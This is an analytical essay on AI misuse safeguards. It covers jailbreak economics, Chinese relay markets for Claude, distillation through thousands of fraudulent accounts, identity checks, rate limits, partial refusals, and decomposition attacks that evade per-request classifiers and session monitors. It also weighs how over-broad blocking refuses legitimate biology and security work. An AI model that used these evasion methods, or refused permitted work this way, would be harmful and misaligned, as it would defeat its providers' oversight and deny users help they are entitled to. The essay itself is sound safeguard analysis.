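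An amateur can't easily match seven hours of an expert's work or pay for it. A teenager with no experience might work for weeks and still fail, and would probably lose interest sooner. But amateurs can copy published jailbreaks. The 10-minute jailbreak in the institute's first test relied on a weakness that was already public, and FAR.AI drew most of its material from public sources. So an amateur's chances depend less on how many hours it takes to discover a jailbreak than on how long a published one keeps working. In July 2026 the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have stopped most amateurs, while those on Grok 4.5 would have stopped far fewer.

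A criminal gang can afford an expert. If breaking into a company is worth $100,000, a $1,400 jailbreak is a minor expense, and even a $66,000 one could pay for itself with a single victim. Quick patching limits what the gang can earn from each jailbreak, but a day may be long enough for an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to get through the institute's hardest simulated network, and a gang could run many copies at once against different companies. Still, 330 hours of work with no guarantee of success is a serious risk for a small group, and many would choose a cheaper model or an older method instead.

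Thousands of hours is very little for a state, since a team of 40 could work 3,000 hours in two weeks. States have more reason to worry about being noticed than about the effort. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. A state might therefore save a good jailbreak for a few important targets, as governments do with expensive exploits.

A terrorist who wants a biological weapon may need a jailbreak to last longer than a hacker would. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips through, because it thinks a novice would need repeated help with problems at many stages of the work. Laboratory work can take months, so a jailbreak that stopped working after 18 days could leave a novice without help partway through. A trained biologist might need only a few answers and could get them all on the first day.

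## Do identity checks and rate limits keep out people who badly want access?

People need an account to jailbreak a company's best model. If they fail an identity check or the provider bans them, they need another account, and if they reach a rate limit, they can continue with a second one. Both safeguards therefore work only to the extent that another account is difficult or expensive to get.

If an account costs *a* dollars, allows *r* requests a day and lasts *T* days before the provider bans it, each request costs the user an extra a/(rT) dollars. Identity checks raise *a*, rate limits lower *r*, and faster detection shortens *T*. For example, an account that costs $10, allows 25 requests a day and lasts 30 days provides 750 requests at an extra 1.3 cents each. Halving the limit or doubling the price of an account would raise that to 2.7 cents. Banning the account after three days would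 raise it to 13 cents.

The best evidence on how easily people get accounts comes from China, where there is a large market for accounts with a company that is trying hard to keep the buyers out.

### China's market in Claude access

*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans, reports that Anthropic opened its public website to users in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and later added many other countries, but never mainland China. To register, users there need a foreign phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another unsupported region. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for photo ID and a live selfie. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on identity checks for AI, because the rules became stricter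 twice in eight months while Chinese programmers still wanted the product.

Many Chinese customers avoid the checks by buying from relays, which they call transfer stations. These servers pool accounts and resell access to the model, so Anthropic sees the accounts but not the people behind them. Relays usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's investigation for the website ChinaTalk. Qian also reported that she could still use Claude in mainland China herself without triggering the identity check.

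Anthropic's new checks don't seem to have made relays much more expensive. When Google blocked the phone carriers that account sellers relied on, account prices rose, so higher relay prices would suggest that Anthropic's checks were having an effect. But six months after the checks began, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean newspaper column, still put the price of American AI in China at 10% of the official price. This figure and the earlier one are both rough, and could hide a modest increase.

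The market is also large. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The relays ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Team Cymru found that over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to one group of 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. If that were typical, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But Team Cymru did not pick the group at random, and some of the 80,000 may have closed before it found the others.

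Selling access has become an ordinary business in parts of Beijing. One occupant of an office building in the Haidian district said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. There may be tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), though IANS got that number third-hand. IANS also reports that some resellers responded to tighter controls by setting up companies abroad and signing business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service.

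Large companies have also gotten around the ownership rule. Anthropic increased its efforts to detect indirect access after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to 袁. Users appealed 398,000 of these bans and won 42,000 of the appeals. Some new accounts lasted only a minute, but one man in China used his for more than a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic then banned him because its system classified him as under 18.

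But Anthropic also earns money from customers who break its rules. In its filing for a stock market listing, it estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have violated its usage policies or commercial terms. 袁 calculates that this would be $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and thinks a considerable part came from China, though the filing's estimate covers every kind of violation. Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This gives providers a financial reason to be lenient with accounts that pay well and do no obvious damage.

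### Who buys, and what they get

Getting round a ban costs less than being an honest customer, partly because relays get their supply at a discount. A flat-fee subscription used to its full allowance provides far more for the money than paying for each request, so a relay can divide one subscription among several people and still make a profit. Relays also use free trial credit, other people's unused allowances and, in some cases, accounts bought with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how common the stolen cards were.

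Some relays cheat their customers by secretly substituting other models. According to Qian, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays and found that many did this. Models sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model. Buyers can't easily check which model they are using and may notice only that it struggles with difficult tasks.

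Relays can also keep a copy of everything that passes through them. Records of a good model writing software are valuable for training other models, and Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, relays make their real profit from these records. She found no proof that relays do this systematically. If they do, the customer gives up private data in exchange for cheap access, and the low price is a poor measure of what it costs to get past Anthropic's checks.

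People who cared about quality paid nearly 80% more for Claude even though a legal alternative was available. The most reputable relays charged $7.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Claude Opus 4.8, compared with $4.20 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Most relay customers are not trying to hurt anybody. Qian's list of customers includes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says that relay buyers want cheap tokens and a way round regional restrictions, and in some cases data for distillation. The market therefore shows that a strict regional ban fails to keep out many people who want a better programming tool. It is harder to say whether a ban would keep out a terrorist, because he would look for different things in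 a seller.

The market also had the unusual advantage of weak enforcement. The Chinese government requires AI services to register, but Qian writes that it has little interest in stopping developers from using American models, and most small relays operate without punishment. Sellers can advertise openly and take payment through ordinary Chinese apps. They would have more trouble in a country where the police wanted to close them down.

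Nobody knows how many people gave up, either. Some programmers must have used a Chinese model instead of sending their employer's code through a stranger's server, but a count of relays doesn't include them. The relay market would look much the same from outside whether the bans had reduced Chinese use of Claude by a tenth or by nine tenths.

A new relay can replace a banned one within hours, even though relays need many customers to make a profit. Most participants run only one part of the business, such as supplying accounts or finding customers, so the suppliers and customers remain when a relay disappears. Closing a large supplier of drug ingredients did much more than limiting what each customer could buy, but such a supplier was harder to replace because only a few factories in the world made pseudoephedrine.

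### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Chinese AI companies have used the same kind of service on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three of them of using Claude's answers to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged roughly 700 exchanges each.

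An average of 670 exchanges per account is low enough to pass for ordinary use. A programmer who sends 30 requests each working day would reach that total in about a month, so a limit strict enough to catch the average account in these campaigns would also catch many honest customers. Usage varied between campaigns, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

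Anthropic described a later, larger campaign in a letter to two US senators dated June 10, 2026. It said operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In the letter, Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on the company, according to Quartz (2026).

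The operators made 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, which is 640,000 a day, or more than seven a second. No rate limit would allow that from one customer, but spread over 25,000 accounts it is about 26 a day each. A limit of 10 a day per account would make the product almost useless for programming, and the operators would have needed 64,000 accounts, about two and a half times as many.

The campaign began in the same month as the selfie checks and two months after Anthropic announced stricter verification for the account types that fraudsters abused most. Neither measure stopped it, though Anthropic was still checking only selected users.

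These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. The figures may also count different kinds of customer together. Anthropic says that one relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House have therefore mistaken a general market for one that Chinese laboratories designed for themselves. Both Anthropic and Qian could be right, since a laboratory can hide among thousands of people using the models for coding.

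Outsiders have trouble telling whether relay traffic is distillation. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back. It thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the messages and did not conclude that they were distillation. Programming tools also send long files and get short edits back, so the imbalance could be innocent.

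Anthropic has had more success looking for patterns across accounts. It noticed thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skills, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

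### A million requests or a few good answers

Pooling accounts still costs money, and the cost grows with the number of requests. An identity check can raise the price of each account if the buyer needs a real person to pass it. Qian mentions a black market connected with Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to prove that each user is a different person. Scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold there for less than $30. If a similar service for AI accounts cost $30, the $10 account in the earlier example would cost $40.

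The table applies that price to three kinds of misuse, with a limit of 25 requests a day. Except for the number of requests in the Alibaba campaign, all the figures are invented for illustration.

| Purpose | Requests | Cost if accounts last 30 days | Cost if accounts last 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on Alibaba's scale | 28.8 million | $1.5 million | $15.4 million |
| Personalised fraud messages | 100,000 | $5,400 | $53,000 |
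| Advice on one dangerous project | 50 | $40 | $40 |

Faster bans could make the fraud unprofitable. If the fraudster expected to steal $20,000, he would make a good profit if accounts lasted a month but a large loss if they lasted three days. The same applies to a criminal searching thousands of companies' systems for a weakness. Rate limits and identity checks are useful against harms like these, where each request brings in little money.

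A large company might pay $15.4 million if distillation saved it more than that in research. But it would also need 384,000 accounts in six weeks, and it might run out of people willing to sell their identities before it ran out of money. So identity checks can slow distillation even when a company could easily afford each account.

The person who needs 50 answers pays $40 in either case. He can ask 25 questions on the first day and 25 on the second, and finish before the ban. A much lower limit would have some effect. OpenAI's standard Business seat came with 15 messages a month to its Pro models, so getting 50 answers would take four months with one seat or one month with four. Either is a small obstacle for someone planning a serious attack.

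He might need many more requests if he had to find his own jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak took an average of about 16 random attempts for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempt involved several questions. Limits and bans can slow this search, but they hardly affect someone who copies another person's jailbreak.

AI agents can also carry out a long job from a single instruction, so a limit on messages does little to slow an attacker compared with a limit on computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-ins cost a median of $168. If each account could use only $20 worth of computing a day, an attack of that size would take nine days on one account, or one day on nine accounts. If accounts cost $40 each, nine would cost $360, which is trivial if the target is worth $100,000. The delay matters more for a criminal with one account, because the provider has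 nine days to notice him.

Limits do help protect honest customers from theft. Relays can profit from other people's accounts, and Willison worries that they will look for poorly protected AI applications and run up the owners' bills. He wants providers to let developers set a spending cap that cuts off access once it is reached. A thief could then resell only what remained under the cap.

### Would a lone attacker gain from a relay?

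Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly reach a powerful model without being traced, through the same kind of relay a Chinese programmer uses. He wouldn't have to show his passport, and if Anthropic banned an account over his questions, the account would be the relay's. Anthropic's 30 days of records on Fable users would include his questions but not his identity.

SOCRadar reports that the security company Mandiant found a hacking group it calls UNC5673 using two popular free programs for running relays. This shows that serious attackers see some value in pooling accounts, but not that they buy from commercial relays, since anyone can run the software privately.

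A commercial relay poses a serious risk to someone with a secret because its operator can read every question. Qian reports warnings from Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail based on customers' data. A programmer may accept that risk for a 90% discount. But if someone asks about nerve agents, the operator could sell information about him to the police or to another criminal. The discount is also worth little to him because he needs so few answers.

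A relay may also pass off a weaker model as the one the buyer wanted. A programmer usually notices quickly, because the code doesn't run, but someone who wants help with laboratory work might not realise for weeks. He can reduce this risk by paying a more reputable relay, though relays' reputations are based mostly on the experience of people writing software.

A relay doesn't remove the model's other safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers can block a dangerous request whoever sends it, so an attacker still needs a jailbreak. The relay helps by supplying new accounts when the provider bans the ones he uses to test it. Qian also points out that providers find it harder to recognise a harmful project when its parts arrive through many innocent-looking accounts.

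A lone attacker who uses a relay is anonymous to the provider but not to whoever runs the relay. If he has an ordinary account in his own name and the provider hasn't asked him for documents, he may well prefer to use that account and hope nobody notices. Relays are more useful to a criminal gang, which makes many requests, expects to lose accounts and may have enough technical skill to run its own relay.

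### What a name adds

An identity check can deter people even if it is easy to pass, because someone planning a crime has to give the provider his name before he starts. That makes it easier for the police to find him afterwards, which means a higher chance of getting caught in the decision model. Few other safeguards burden criminals so much more than honest customers, who only have to spend a few minutes photographing a passport.

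Identity checks should work best on people who have a lot to lose and would use their own documents, such as an employee with a grudge or a student tempted by fraud. There are no published figures on how many of them an AI company's identity check has deterred. The drug buyers in Tennessee used more than 70 false IDs, which suggests that people want to avoid leaving a record and that determined groups find a way to.

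Knowing who users are also helps only if someone acts on that knowledge. Anthropic used technical data, without needing identity documents, to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and to match information from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. But the researchers worked in China for companies that benefited from what they did, so being identified may have had few consequences for them.

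It also isn't clear what law they would have broken. Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which Wolf cited as an example of how export controls might change, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026. Without a law that applies, a provider can close accounts or sue for breach of contract, but neither is much of a threat to someone overseas.

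When a relay uses somebody else's identity, the name on the account leads to the wrong person. Qian describes recruiters who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will pass identity checks for others. Fraudsters can later use the same face and documents to open bank accounts. If an attacker used an account verified this way, the police might first visit someone in Kenya who had once let a stranger scan his face for a few dollars. Stricter checks can therefore harm people who have never used the product.

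### When a provider needs to know everyone

In June 2026, an order covering foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To keep out only those users, the company would have needed to know every user's nationality. Knowing their locations would not have been enough, because the order covered a French citizen in Chicago but not an American in Paris.

A passport shows its holder's nationality, but Anthropic had asked only some users for one. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that the company's privacy policy, updated that month, says users may have to provide government ID "in certain circumstances". A passport from the person who opened an account also wouldn't show the nationality of everyone using it, since a company may share one account among hundreds of employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,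 Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check everyone who used the models, including those who reached them through another company's software. This would have been a huge burden on honest users, and relays could still have bought verified accounts. Selective checks are less of a burden because most users never face one, but the provider then knows very little about most of its customers.

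### Stronger models for vetted users

Providers can also use identity checks to open a model to people they trust. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than Fable. It first released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Other organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Vetting also helped Anthropic's partners regain access after the government intervened. According to Anthropic, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the order on both models. The more dangerous model came back first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

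OpenAI also requires identity verification for access to some of its models. Each person can verify only one organisation, so a buyer who wants a thousand verified organisations needs a thousand people to verify them.

Vetting every user of a popular chatbot would be impractical, but a provider can vet a few hundred organisations. It can ask what they do, speak to the people in charge and check that their use of the model matches the answers. Pooling is also harder to hide, because a vetted hospital or power company that suddenly sends seven requests a second will attract attention. If it resells its access, the provider knows whom to cut off, whereas a relay that controls 20,000 ordinary accounts can lose any one of them without much trouble.

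Restricting a model to vetted users is close to a barrier for most outsiders. Paying more for an ordinary account doesn't get them in, and a jailbreak is useless without access to the model. A well-funded state could still recruit an employee of an approved organisation or steal that employee's login. It might also set up a respectable-looking company, as resellers have reportedly done to sign ordinary business contracts. But this would take months of preparation that a single ban could undo, which is far more friction than buying a $40 account.

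This protection makes access harder for legitimate users who don't fit the application form. A volunteer who maintains free software that banks rely on may have no employer to vouch for her, and a small company abroad may wait much longer for approval than a large American one. Until they get access, they have to look for flaws using a model whose classifiers also block many harmless requests.

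## What do partial refusals hold back?

An attacker with an account still has to get useful answers from the model. Providers can partially refuse by keeping answers general, blocking only the riskiest kinds of request, or passing a request to a weaker model.

### General answers

OpenAI calls its general answers "safe completions". Older models such as o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so their responses depended heavily on wording. OpenAI asked o3 its fireworks question in two versions that requested the same figures. The model answered one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

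Safe-completion training rewards a model based on its answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A seriously unsafe answer scores zero for safety, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so its reward is low. The model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the rules allow, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work without instructions for stealing a car.

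OpenAI tested the new training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which had this training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. On a separate set of biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 is also a newer and more capable model, which may explain part of the improvement. When OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained to give safe completions was about as safe on biology as the one trained to refuse, and more helpful. OpenAI graded each answer separately, so these results don't show what a person could put together from several answers.

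### Fable 5's categories and safety margin

Anthropic sorts computer security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders do the same thing.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
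| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block many |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic splits finding software flaws into two categories because the uplift differs. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic would like Fable to find it too, since defenders gain more from learning about it than attackers do.

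Classifiers make mistakes near the line between harmful and harmless requests, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits what some jailbreaks can reach, because a person who gets slightly past the classifiers may find only harmless material that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic describes the bypass that led to Fable's suspension in June this way.

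A wider margin can stop more dangerous requests, but at the same time block many more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests and a million harmless ones about computer security. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99% and 5%. The number of dangerous requests that get through falls from 50 to 10, while the number of harmless requests blocked rises from 10,000 to 50,000. The provider blocks another 1,000 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. If each block wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, stopping a dangerous request costs $1,000, which is worthwhile if the request would have led to a $100,000 break-in but not if the attacker simply rewords it and gets through.

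When Fable blocks a request, it passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user, which makes the block less disruptive. Blocked requests about computer security went to Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable returned in July 2026. Most honest users still get a good answer this way, but the safeguard withholds from attackers only the help that Fable could have given and Opus couldn't.

### How harmless answers add up

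The main objection to partial refusals is that a person can get a dangerous result from answers that each look harmless. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. One person died and seven were injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could probably have answered the same questions, so the model may have given him little extra help.

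To measure uplift, Brown and colleagues needed questions that an attacker couldn't answer without a strong model. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept 50 about biology. Models with safety training refused these questions, weak models without safeguards usually got them wrong, and strong models without safeguards agreed on the answers. The researchers then had a weak model divide each question into innocent-looking parts, send them to a strong model, and use the replies to choose an answer.

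GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly, so it scored only 1.3%. Spreading the questions over many requests raised the score to between 45% and 51%, while the best ordinary jailbreak tried on GPT-5 reached 19%. Spreading out the requests helped most against models that refused a lot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, ordinary jailbreaks did better.

A score of 51% is less impressive than it sounds because the questions were multiple choice, and a real project doesn't come with a list of answers that includes the right one. If the questions had four options, like the test they were adapted from, guessing would score 25%. The weak model still scored about twice that on questions chosen because weak models couldn't answer them.

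Later research found the same problem with AI agents. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data and tampering with financial records, and split them into pieces. Leading agents refused most of the whole tasks but far fewer of the pieces. Three classifiers that judged each piece on its own rated about 97% of the pieces harmless.

A weaker model can also do the planning. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave difficult hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. It solved none of them alone, but 37–40% when it could hand out small jobs to the stronger GPT-5.2 without revealing their purpose. A monitor that checked one session at a time caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. Falling back to a weaker model offers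 no protection in such cases, because the classifier never receives a request that would trigger the fallback.

Criminals and spies already split their operations into tasks that look harmless. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers went after about thirty targets by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic later uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

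### What a novice can't fill in

Attackers don't necessarily get everything they need this way. GPT-5 still declined about half of the smaller questions in the biology test, and the answers it withheld may include what a novice can't supply, such as the judgement to notice that a procedure has gone wrong. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it gives a lower rating to jailbreaks that produce a mixture of good and bad answers, since the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

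This is plausible, but neither the biology test nor the hacking exercises involved novices. A better test would give some novices full answers and others partial ones, then compare how far each group got with a harmless laboratory task. The argument is also weaker for hacking than for biology. In the hacking exercises, software planned the work and checked whether it had succeeded, so a novice could have left both jobs to the software. In a laboratory, somebody still has to handle the materials and notice what went wrong.

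### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

A person who uses a jailbreak to get the part a model withheld may get a worse answer than the model would give without safeguards. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If b is the model's accuracy without safeguards and j is its accuracy when jailbroken, the tax is (b − j)/b. A model that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy has a jailbreak tax of 25%.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions with known answers, many of them ordinary mathematics problems. They tried eight jailbreaks. Some barely affected the models' accuracy, while one reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%. An attacker who didn't already know the right answers might not have noticed the drop.

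Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in better models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can jailbreak the best model may therefore have little reason to use a weaker one.

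The strongest jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On the three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, it bypassed the classifiers on 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers arguing that a model is safe not count on jailbreaks to make its answers worse.

The performance lost to jailbreaking may still matter for long projects. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced it by an average of 40%. Small losses also compound. If a jailbreak made success 7.7% less likely at each of ten independent steps, the chance of completing all ten would fall by 55%, unless the person could retry the steps that failed.

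When a model was willing to answer a question directly, Brown and colleagues got worse results by splitting the question up than by asking it whole. Splitting loses accuracy and takes the attacker more effort, but when the model refuses a question, the alternative is usually no answer at all.

### Looking for the pattern

If the danger lies in the combination of requests, a provider can evaluate them together. Brown and colleagues tried this in their biology study by keeping each user's most suspicious requests and using a model to evaluate them as a group. Their better monitor ranked misuse above harmless use 86% of the time, compared with 71% when it evaluated requests one by one. But users could still hide by asking many innocent questions, and catching them then meant more false alarms.

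Detecting when misuse begins is harder still. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of a monitor on conversations between users and AI agents. The best could rank a conversation containing split-up misuse above a harmless one about 95% of the time, but none was good at telling when the conversation turned harmful. This limits their use for stopping attacks, because an early alarm may interrupt innocent work, and a late one may come after data has been stolen and can't be taken back.

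An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that looked at each session separately. Both monitors refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The grouping monitor also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because people tended to reuse similar attempts even after changing accounts. Monitoring of this kind could make it harder to search for a jailbreak.

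A false alarm rate of 1.5% would be a serious problem on a popular service. A typical test mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones, and at that rate the monitor would have interrupted about 400 of the harmless ones. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew.

Monitoring also fails if nothing connects an attacker's accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods in this situation, and each either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. An identity check that makes new accounts harder to get can help even if it deters few people by itself, because an attacker with only a few accounts has to reveal more of the pattern in each one.

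### Monitoring inside a company

A provider has to keep records to find patterns, and many businesses don't want their data kept. Banks and hospitals often insist that an AI company delete their conversations immediately. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, then worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It announced the system in September 2026 and began a public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

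The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen login details. The systems send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The customer's security staff then have to investigate, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

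Warning the company should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using an employee's account, because the company wants to stop them. It would work badly if the company itself were misusing Claude. A front company, for example, would receive the warnings about its own behaviour, although the classifiers would still block individual requests. The system therefore depends on Anthropic knowing who its business customers are.

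### What honest users lose

A broad block can stop many legitimate questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from people trying to understand their own test results. It considered this better than delaying the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise classifier, introduced that August, cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

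If the new classifier stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did, most of the earlier blocks prevented very little harm. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it does not give a rate. The improvement also did not help anyone who needed the model during its first two months.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Such work often looks dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give researchers access through vetting, since it can't tell from their questions alone whether they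 are making a medicine or a weapon.

Security professionals have a similar complaint. Testing a client's defences and looking for flaws in return for a reward are ordinary jobs, but Fable includes them in its high-risk category. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* argues that many current refusal policies block useful defensive work while remaining easy to evade. In its example, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the stated purpose was different. Such policies may refuse testers who describe an attack accurately, and attackers can evade them by lying about the purpose.

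Irregular proposes comparing how much an answer would contribute to an attack with how much it would help a defender. This would make decisions more consistent, but Irregular accepts that judging each request individually would still miss a task spread over many requests. A wider safety margin also does little about attackers whose requests all look like routine programming, and it blocks more of the defenders who ask openly.

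Defenders can still do much of their work with a fallback model, and vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos. But a firm without that access has to work with the weaker model, while a criminal may be willing to spend a week getting the stronger one to help.

### When the missing part is a barrier

A partial refusal is a barrier to a particular person, rather than friction, only if they need the missing part, can't work it out from the answers they have, and can't get it from another source. Other sources include the same model on another day, with a jailbreak or through another account.

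In OpenAI's fireworks example, withholding the figures only adds friction, because a manufacturer's data sheet contains them. But if only Fable and a few of the world's best hackers have an ability, withholding it could stop an ordinary criminal who can't jailbreak Fable or hire one of those hackers, though it would only delay a state with its own experts.

A barrier can also turn into friction without any change to the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. On its proposed scale, a jailbreak that let an attacker find the flaw then would have been rated severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

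## What do people do after an AI system refuses or bans them?

People who can't get what they want from a model can give up, reword the request, open another account, switch to another company's model, or run an open-weight model themselves. Paid testers keep trying because that is their job, so their results are weak evidence of which option real misusers choose. The best evidence comes from court cases and AI companies' published reports on people they have caught.

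Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the most detailed of these reports, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included spies, extortionists, propagandists and weapons engineers. Many were refused, blocked or banned. Anthropic describes what some of them did next, and most of those kept going.

### The people who gave up

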